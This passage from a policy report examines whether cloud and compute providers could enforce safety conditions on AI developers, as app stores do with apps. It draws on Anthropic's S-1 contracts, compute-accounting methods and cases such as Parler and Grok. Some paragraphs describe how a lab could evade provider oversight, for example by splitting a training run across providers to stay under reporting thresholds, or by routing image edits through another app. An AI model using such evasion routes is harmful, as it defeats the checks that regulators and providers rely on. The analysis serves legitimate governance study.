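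The April report also describes a way around Apple's enforcement. Uncensored AI, an App Store app from a developer in Tokyo, sent pictures to xAI for editing. When the testers asked it to show a woman topless, it did. The developer said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such content, and tightened the settings. The Grok app refused these requests while xAI's model still carried them out for another app in the same store. App review has to catch each app that uses a model separately, while a platform that controlled access to the model itself could set one condition for all of them.

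### Which rules hold and which slip

App stores seem best at enforcing rules that software can check with a clear yes or no, such as whether the login works, whether the app copies another, or whether it asks for location data it doesn't need. A store can apply these rules to millions of submissions at little cost, and small app developers have no way to contest them.

Even a powerful company may be unable to escape this kind of rule. Apple withheld 39 apps made by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, from its American store to comply with a law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and restored them on 13 February 2025 after an executive order. To apply the law, Apple only had to establish who owned the apps, and it had no discretion to make exceptions.

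Enforcement is worse where reviewers have to use judgement, as the argument over bikinis shows, and where the product can change after approval. Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions in 2025 for hidden or undocumented features, but the 59,000 fraudulent apps still got in. AI apps make enforcement harder because the owner of a model like Grok runs it on its own servers and can change what it will produce without sending Apple a new version. Reviewers can also try only a few of the requests that millions of people will make.

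It is harder to establish whether stores go easier on powerful companies. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* mentions earlier suspicions of this about Meta's apps. Apple removed more than two dozen obscure apps soon after receiving their names, whereas it held several rounds of private negotiation with Grok's developer. But Apple also warned some developers of obscure apps and gave them a chance to fix the problems. The suspicion is reasonable, though one dispute with one large company can't settle it, and a store has other reasons to keep an app with many lawful uses.

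### Would a store without review be worse?

Apple and Google can reply that these failures have to be weighed against what would happen without any review. In 2025, Google found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, compared with the 1.75 million rule-breaking apps it kept out of the store. Apple blocked 28,000 illegitimate apps on pirate storefronts, including malware and stolen copies of other apps.

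The comparison is weaker than it looks. Google doesn't give the number of harmless apps from outside its store, so the 27 million can't be expressed as a rate, and the total for its own store covers all rule violations, not just malware. Apple's comparison is with pirate storefronts, which are about the worst alternative it could have picked. A well-run rival store would be a fairer comparison.

Some review is probably better than none. Apple rejected hundreds of thousands of submissions for privacy violations alone, and without review those apps would have entered the store. But this doesn't show that the reviewer has to control the only store. Google found 27 million malicious apps with Play Protect, a scanner on the phone that examines apps from any source. Google does this without taking a commission on those apps or deciding which stores may carry them.

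App stores may have made one part of the problem with nudify apps worse. Websites offer the same service, so the images would exist without any app store. But in an app store, the product can also appear in Apple's search suggestions, be advertised at the top of the results, and carry an age rating that presents it to parents as suitable for a 13-year-old.

On the other hand, a store gives people somewhere to complain. The makers of the apps gave addresses in places such as Armenia, Pakistan and Hong Kong, and many never answered the Tech Transparency Project's emails. San Francisco's city attorney could write to two companies in California instead of pursuing the makers of 13 apps. Once someone had named the offending apps, Apple and Google could remove dozens of them within days. A regulator could not easily have done that by pursuing each maker.

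## Who depends on whom when AI labs rent from clouds and sell through them?

When Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI risked losing its place on the iPhone, while Apple risked little more than some commission. A cloud company that made a similar threat to a leading AI developer would have far more to lose, because the developer is often one of its biggest customers. The cloud company may also resell the developer's models and own a valuable stake in the developer.

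An AI developer pays a cloud company for compute. The cloud company invests in the developer and keeps a share of the revenue when it sells the developer's models. By contrast, an app store's relationship with an app developer consists almost entirely of the commission.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published a Form S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November. An American company files this form before it first sells shares to the public.

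### Paying for compute

Anthropic spent 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). As of 2 November, its multiyear commitments for compute and infrastructure totaled $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). About 31% of that total is minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity.

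The table lists these minimums alongside Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The last column, from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compares a year's payments under each contract with the supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave early | Yearly payments as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
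| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon does the same | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it hasn't delivered | 2.1% |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | 63% |

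App developers make no such promises. The hiking company in the earlier example can stop selling through Apple at any time and owe nothing for the sales it no longer makes.

The contracts restrict the clouds as well. Apple can change its terms at any time, but Amazon can't rewrite an agreement that runs to 2036 on its own. If Amazon cut off Anthropic over a safety dispute that the agreement didn't cover, Amazon would probably be in breach, and Anthropic might no longer owe its minimum payments. Amazon may have kept a right to suspend service in some circumstances. Outsiders can't easily check, because the 33 exhibits described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) include financing agreements and a chip lease but apparently no cloud hosting contract.

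A cloud company has a better chance to add a safety condition when an AI developer comes back for more capacity, which leading developers do often. Anthropic signed its main Google agreement in March 2026 and was still amending it in October. The agreement's minimum rose from about $114.5 billion in the first version of the S-1 to $121.3 billion a week later. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $245 billion of commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June.

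SpaceXAI has the clearest power to end its contract with Anthropic, since either company can do so on 90 days' notice after early 2027. But it also depends on Anthropic, which gives it one of the strongest reasons not to. Some smaller suppliers depend on Anthropic in the same way, and companies in this position could hardly discipline it. Anthropic's annual payments to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, equal 39% of Akamai's revenue, and its annual payments to Nscale, a young data-centre company, are about 23 times Nscale's revenue.

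### The resale share

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That 48% was about $7.8 billion.

Reuters estimated the clouds' cut for 2025 from a confidential draft of the filing. According to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which relays the report, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google that year. The two companies received about $351 million of it, or 16%, close to the 15% that Apple charges small sellers. At the same rate, the clouds would have received about $1.25 billion for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute. The $1.25 billion figure is rough, because the terms with each cloud are private and may have changed. But even if it is off by a factor of two, the payment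 that most resembles an app-store commission is much smaller than the compute bill.

When Anthropic sells through a cloud, it counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and books the cloud's cut as a cost of sales, marketing and partners. It says the cloud is only an agent in the sale because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service itself. OpenAI reportedly told investors and employees that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The choice of method makes little difference to Anthropic's apparent dependence on marketplaces, which supplied 47% of its 2025 revenue by its own method and would have supplied about 43% if it had counted only what it kept.

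Like Apple, the clouds often collect the customer's money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. The filing warns that a dispute or delay could hurt Anthropic's cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer. It also warns that the clouds can see Anthropic's prices and terms, which could affect how they allocate compute and how hard they promote its models. Apple can also see what app developers charge, but it doesn't usually supply their largest input.

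Anthropic keeps about 84 cents of each dollar of sales it makes through a cloud. Ignoring the cost of selling directly, it would gain from leaving the marketplaces only if it kept more than 84% of those sales. It probably couldn't keep that many if it left every cloud at once, since by its own account the clouds' sales forces reach customers on a scale that no single company could easily copy. Losing one marketplace would be less serious, because a business that buys Claude through Amazon can buy it through Google or from Anthropic instead, though it may have to renegotiate prices and move some software. By contrast, an iPhone owner may need a different phone to get an app that Apple has removed.

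### The clouds as shareholders

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026 and had promised up to $15 billion more. Fortune (2026) cites an April filing that valued Amazon's stake at roughly $74 billion. By 30 September, Amazon valued it on its books at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years. In one quarter of the first half of the year, Amazon booked more income from this investment than it earned from advertising, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

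These paper gains depend on how one values the company. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same loan notes on the same day differed by $15.7 billion. Still, a 10% fall in the value of Amazon's stake would cost it about $24 billion, or more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. Apple has no comparable stake in the companies whose apps it reviews.

Amazon's and Google's large stakes in Anthropic give them little say in how it behaves. Their agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. Most of their shares carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the board. A cloud company that wanted safer conduct from Anthropic would have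 to ask for it as a supplier or reseller.

The investment agreements contain conditions. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google has offered up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain compute agreements, and it can defer part of the money if Anthropic misses the targets. Broadcom, which leases chip equipment to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

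AI developers and their suppliers can therefore write contracts that release money in stages or make it more expensive after a breach. But the conditions they have made public concern chips and revenue, and the companies have redacted many of the details.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that it couldn't convert into shares without passing its 12% limit. When these loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding some of what it owes Anthropic under other agreements, much as Apple takes its commission before paying app developers.

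### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

Microsoft was once much closer to Apple's position. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Later, only OpenAI itself and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, could sell access to OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, including revenue from OpenAI's own sales, as if Apple took a commission on everything an app developer sold anywhere.

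An unusual clause in the agreement excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built it. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the companies rewrote the clause so that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI. Until the panel verified such a claim, Microsoft would keep its revenue share and its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through the cloud. In the same deal, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business.

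In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, ending Microsoft's exclusivity and capping OpenAI's revenue-share payments. OpenAI had negotiated its way out of the most app-store-like terms in the industry over several rounds, while Microsoft remained its shareholder and a major supplier. The AGI clause also shows how hard it may be to write a safety condition, since billions of dollars depended on a term so vague that the companies had to arrange for a panel to apply it.

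OpenAI now has several large suppliers. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. These totals include maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. For $688 billion of the contracts, no public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel.

Microsoft, meanwhile, earns more from OpenAI than ever. In the financial year to June 2026, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the next three months, it recorded another $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue. That was more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY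 on OpenAI*, describes an outside analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

### Two customers in the backlog

Cloud companies also report a backlog, which is contracted revenue they haven't yet earned. The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts with the backlogs of Amazon's cloud and of Microsoft's commercial business at 30 September 2026. Microsoft's total, from its *FY27 Q1* results, includes office software and other products besides cloud computing.

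| | Backlog | OpenAI contracts | Anthropic contracts | Both, compared with backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $578 billion | $138 billion | $110 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $250 billion | $45 billion | 44% |

The percentages are approximate because they use the contracts' full value, although the customers have already spent some of the money, and a backlog may leave out parts of a contract that aren't yet firm. They could also be too low. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of a backlog then worth $625 billion. Google is harder to assess because the 2026 filings of its parent, Alphabet, mention only "a private company" rather than naming Anthropic.

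No single app is nearly this important to Apple. Apple doesn't publish the App Store's revenue, but during Epic's lawsuit in 2021 an Apple executive testified that Fortnite had earned the company more than $100 million in commissions. Even twice that amount would be less than 0.1% of Apple's revenue of about $275 billion in the 2020 financial year alone. Apple removed Fortnite in August 2020, and it didn't return in the United States for almost five years. Microsoft couldn't drop OpenAI like that without a serious loss.

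The value of a backlog also depends on the customer's ability to pay. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic uses this revenue to help pay its compute bills, so a cloud company that expelled Anthropic from its marketplace would make it harder for Anthropic to pay the tens of billions of dollars it owes that company.

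### Who could better bear a break?

A leading lab with several clouds has no immediate shortage of money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year. It raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

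Anthropic would struggle to replace Amazon's computing capacity, though. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is about $11 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts, or a third of what it owes the three big clouds. Other clouds may not have that much spare capacity. In late October Microsoft told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned. For the first months after a break with Amazon, Anthropic would probably have to limit customers' use of its models or slow its research.

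If Amazon and Anthropic broke off their relationship while chips were scarce, Amazon could rent the freed capacity to someone else. It would have more trouble recovering the value of its stake in Anthropic if the break did the company lasting damage. Anthropic would therefore suffer more at first, but Amazon could lose as much or more over several years. Both have good reasons to avoid a complete break, so a threat of one from either side is hard to believe. A threat to refuse *additional* capacity is more credible, because refusing would cost Amazon less and break no existing contract.

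A mid-sized lab with one cloud is in a much weaker position. Labs of this size rarely publish their contracts, so take a hypothetical lab that spends $500 million a year on Amazon's cloud and makes half its sales through Amazon's marketplace. Its payments would be about 0.07% of Amazon's revenue, so it would matter to Amazon about as much as Fortnite did to Apple. If Amazon cut it off, the lab would lose half its sales and its ability to train and serve models, all at once. It could look for another cloud, but without Anthropic's cash it might not last long enough to move.

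The app-store comparison works well here, but cloud companies are least able to pressure the leading labs, which usually build the most capable models.

A start-up that builds on others' models needs no large supply of chips. It usually pays per request, and it can often switch models by changing some code and repeating its tests, so it could survive a break with one supplier better than the mid-sized lab could. But it has almost no bargaining power, because the supplier would hardly notice losing it. If every major platform applied the same rule, the start-up would have to accept it. The rule could govern how the start-up used a model, but not how the model's maker had trained it.

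Anthropic may rely heavily on a few of these companies for revenue. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, and Anthropic warns that most of its big customers have no long-term contract. If either of those two customers builds its products on Claude, cutting it off would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about the same percentage as losing OpenAI would reduce Microsoft's.

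## What can a compute provider check, and when can it refuse?

A cloud company can hold an AI developer to a safety condition only if it can detect a violation and its contract lets it act. Apple can do both with app developers because it runs each app before approving it and can revoke the app's certificate at its sole discretion. A cloud company usually can't inspect what its customers run on its chips, and it may have promised to keep supplying those customers for years.

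### Four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. It models the scheme partly on banks, which keep records, check identities and block illicit transfers for governments.

Securing means protecting models and data from theft. The provider looks after the building, hardware and network, and the customer controls which of its own staff have access. According to the paper, this normally stops opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. The American government has added little since. In January 2025 it put export controls on some model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues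 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Cloud companies already keep records because they need them for billing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also required owners of the largest computing clusters to report them to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Verifying means checking who a customer is and whether it uses the chips as it has declared. Providers have most of the data for this, but few legal duties to use it.

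Enforcement can range from slowing a job down to closing an account. Any provider can close an account, but picking out one forbidden model among a customer's jobs is much harder and, according to the paper, currently impossible without looking at the customer's code or data.

### What bills and hardware show

Suppose a mid-sized lab rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. The table, adapted from Heim and colleagues, shows what its cloud company could learn.

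| Information | What it helps to establish | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number of chips and hours rented | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job is training or serving, and its size | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
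| How hard each chip is working | The same, more precisely | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and how the lab is training it | No, by design | Does not apply |

The provider first checks who the customer is. A determined customer can hide behind a shell company, so the paper suggests borrowing the stricter checks that banks use for risky clients, such as finding out who ultimately owns the business. Very few customers rent chips on this scale, which keeps down the cost of checking them.

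A provider can also check the type of job, which the paper calls workload classification. When a lab trains a large model, thousands of chips usually work at a steady pace for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. When it serves a model to customers, requests and answers constantly flow in and out. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns in records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre, and it could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

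That result may not hold in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and real customers vary much more. An error rate of 5% is also high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The paper therefore proposes that the provider first ask the customer to declare what it will use the chips for. Software then compares the declaration with the hardware data, and staff follow up when the two disagree or the software is unsure.

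The patterns are probably less distinct now than in 2024. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Producing those answers uses a chip in much the same way as serving customers does.

### Counting the operations

The last step is to estimate how much computation a job used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The basic formula is

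operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the lab's chips average 40% of that, 30 days of work comes to

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

This is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The maker of such a model has extra duties, including the incident reports mentioned earlier.

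But the 40% utilisation was a guess. At 34%, which Heim and colleagues assume in one of their examples, the total is 8.8 × 10^24 and the lab is below the threshold. The provider cannot settle a case this close from the bill alone. It would have to read the on-chip counters that record the chips' work, or estimate that work from power use and memory traffic. It would also need to know how much of the work went into one model.

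A bill is more useful for ruling customers out. Even at 100% utilisation, a customer with fewer than about 3,850 H100s could not reach 10^25 operations in 30 days. The limit is about 1,900 if the customer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The provider can therefore rule out nearly all of its customers without examining anything they do.

The leading labs are at the other extreme. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceX leased to Anthropic in May 2026, holds roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). If each were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% utilisation, together they would pass 10^25 operations in about 32 hours. A provider doesn't need to measure compute to know that Anthropic trains large models. Compute accounting is more useful for finding labs that are approaching the threshold, or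 customers who want to avoid notice.

### What the data leave out

A provider can learn almost nothing about a model's safety from these measurements. The amount of computation is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train good models with less, which is why Heim and colleagues say any threshold needs constant re-evaluation. A safety test also looks like any other small serving job to the provider, who can't tell whether the lab ran it, let alone whether the model passed.

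A model's conduct is no easier for a compute provider to check. When xAI stopped Grok from undressing women in photographs, the chips running it would have used about as much power and exchanged about as much data as before. Apple's reviewers could detect the change by using the app.

A cloud company could learn more by reading its customers' code and data, but it generally promises not to, except as needed to keep the service running or comply with the law. AI developers have good reason to insist on this promise, since several big cloud companies train competing models.

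One way around the problem is confidential computing. Some chips, including the H100, can run a program in a sealed area that the cloud company can't see into, and then issue proof of what ran there. An AI developer could in principle prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, while keeping the model secret. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. The proof would also show only that the test took place, so someone would still have to decide whether it was a good test.

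A safety condition in a compute contract therefore needs evidence from outside the cloud, such as test reports, security audits and incident records, preferably checked by someone other than the AI developer. The provider can check some conditions with its own data, though. If a lab promises to finish certain tests before its next large training run, the provider can see whether a job of that size has started. It could also refuse access to the extra chips until the lab hands over the results. Heim and colleagues suggest something similar for legal duties, with the provider withholding compute until the developer proves it has notified the government.

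### What the law makes clouds check

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report any deal they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not avoid the duty to report by ignoring warning signs.

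Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, threaten privacy and make American clouds less competitive. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, the date of the copy that AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarises, and it does not appear to have become law since. Trump had revoked Biden's order by that date, which removed the basis for the rule's AI reporting duty. The rule also would not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic when they rented chips in the United States.

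Export controls have added narrower checks. A January 2026 rule eased the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It also requires exporters to describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list any intended remote users in China and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The larger change took effect on 19 November 2026. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent one in Malaysia, for example. Under the new rule, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose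 headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the American rule covers much smaller customers than the European one.

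Morrison Foerster points out that the rule is hard to avoid. It counts data centres that share work over a network as one, covers chips already installed if their owner later starts using them for a restricted customer, and applies to American chips built into foreign equipment. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

A data centre can comply with the rule by checking where a customer's parent company is based and counting its chips. Providers can already see both, which is probably one reason the rule is workable. But it requires a licence for a Chinese lab and not for an American one, regardless of either lab's safety practices. The EU does regulate the safety of large models, but it puts the duties on the model's maker rather than on the company that rented out the chips.

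### When clouds have refused

Amazon's best-known refusal to provide cloud services involved Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Amazon suspended Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, with about a day's notice. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence, and that Parler could not reliably remove such material. Apple and Google removed Parler's app the same weekend.

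Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Amazon replied that it could suspend a customer immediately for breaching its terms, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with a smaller host. Amazon's case was easy in some ways because the offending posts were public, Parler was a minor customer, and the contract allowed suspension. Evidence that an AI model is unsafe is unlikely to be as clear as those posts were.

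The case of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, is closer to the AI problem because the evidence was private. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. That spring, the company had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services and said it found no evidence of a breach.

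After the report, Microsoft looked again, and in September it announced that it had found evidence for parts of the story and had switched off certain storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records, such as those showing the customer's storage use in the Netherlands, and had not read the customer's content. So the kind of data that Heim and colleagues describe helped establish a breach, but only after journalists had told Microsoft what to look for. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted.

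A customer with enough bargaining power can try to bar a provider in advance from refusing service. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three outlets, citing leaked government documents, reported that the contract bars both companies from suspending the government's access, even if the government breaches their terms of service, and that they would face penalties if they suspended it. Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agreed to follow its terms. Both accounts could be true if the ministries accepted the terms but the companies gave up the power to enforce them by suspending access.

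A leading AI developer could ask for similar protection, but a long contract that doesn't let the compute provider leave over safety may already give the developer most of it.

### Musk's right to reclaim

SpaceX has publicly reserved a right to withdraw compute on AI safety grounds. In May 2026, after SpaceX agreed to rent chips to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote on X that the company would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps for humanity, and that it could "reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". No other large provider seems to have publicly claimed a comparable right over the chips it rents out, though most of these contracts are private.

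It isn't clear that the right exists. Roytburg notes that it was missing from the official announcement and may not be in the contract. If the contract uses Musk's wording, the right is a poor model for a safety condition, because it sets no standard of harm and names nobody to judge the evidence. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Because Musk also owns a competing model, Grok, and had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, Anthropic could hardly tell whether his decision was about safety or business.

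Apart from Musk's claim, SpaceX has its ordinary right to leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces how this right changed between the two companies' filings. Under the terms SpaceX published in June, either side could give notice after the first three months. By October, the companies had more than doubled the monthly payment and delayed the earliest notice date to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX can use this right without proving harm, but it would be too slow to help in an emergency because Anthropic would keep the chips until at least April 2027.

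It is unclear whether SpaceX would give up the revenue from Anthropic. SpaceX told regulators in June that it could "easily" rent the capacity to others because chips were so scarce. That claim supported its argument that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts. By the third quarter, one customer was supplying 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, more than the American government did, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*.

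SpaceX could be much stricter with its smaller tenants. Reflection AI, a start-up that trains its own models, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 3% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, so SpaceX could afford to lose Reflection over a broken safety promise.

### Where a refused customer can go

An AI developer that loses its cloud provider, or dislikes the provider's conditions, has several alternatives, though some are realistic only for the richest labs.

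The most complete way for a developer to avoid a compute provider's conditions is to build its own data centre. Musk's xAI did this in 2024 with Colossus 1, so no outside cloud could set conditions for training Grok there. Apple had leverage over Grok's distribution, but nobody had comparable leverage over its supply of compute. A private contract can't stop a developer from avoiding oversight by supplying itself. Heim and colleagues would have the law do so by treating a company's own data centres like rented ones.

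Forkast describes an arrangement in which a specially created company buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic, while lenders rely on Broadcom's credit. Anthropic therefore needs less ordinary cloud capacity, but it still depends on Broadcom, Google's chips and whoever houses those chips.

A developer can also protect itself by dividing its work among several clouds. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But spare capacity is scarce, so the protection is only partial. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that SpaceX could stop supplying Anthropic before much of the replacement capacity arrives.

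A lab could also hide a large training run by dividing it between cloud providers. It could do 6 × 10^24 operations of training at one provider, then copy the half-trained model to a second and do the same again. The finished model would be over the EU's threshold, but neither provider would have seen a job that crossed it. Heim and colleagues suggest watching the speed of computation as well as the total, since a provider should question a customer running fast enough to cross the threshold in a normal training period. Providers could also compare records, though competition law may limit what rivals can share. Splitting one training run between distant providers at the same time is harder, because the chips need very fast connections to one another.

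A developer could also avoid a large provider's conditions by moving to a smaller or foreign cloud. Parler made such a move, but a website needs far less from its host than an AI developer does. Few small companies have 10,000 advanced chips free, and a lab that wants ten times as many has only a handful of providers to ask. A new provider with empty data centres may demand less on safety than an established one because it needs customers more. The November rule applies to American chips in foreign data centres, but a safety condition in Amazon's contracts would apply only to Amazon's cloud.

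Finally, an AI developer can buy chips instead of renting them. Under SpaceX's original agreements with Anthropic, signed in May 2026, the rent was about $3,850 per chip per month ($1.25 billion for about 325,000 chips). At that price, the mid-sized lab's 30-day job would cost roughly $38 million. Buying 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100 in recent years, would cost $300 million, not including the building and electricity. Buying might still be cheaper for a lab that trains all year, but the lab would need the money at the start.

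Chinese companies face a legal barrier as well. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), exporters still need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, even when the chips are going to another country. An American lab buying chips for use in the United States does not face this barrier.

Egan and Heim see a major difference between selling chips and renting them. A cloud company can limit or end a customer's access at any time, at least technically, while an exporter cannot take back chips or control their use once they have shipped. Nvidia could ask for a safety promise before a sale, but it would have no account to suspend if the buyer later broke the promise.

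## What do platforms that host or sell models already require?

A company that sells or hosts a model can judge it better than a company that only rents out chips, because it can send requests to the model and read the answers, much as Apple's reviewers try out an app. But these platforms' published terms seldom require AI developers to meet a safety standard. Most of the conditions apply to customers who use the model, and the model's developer writes many of those conditions.

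### Who binds whom in a cloud marketplace

Amazon sells access to AI models through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry, and Google has a similar catalogue. A business picks a model, sends it requests and usually pays for what it uses.

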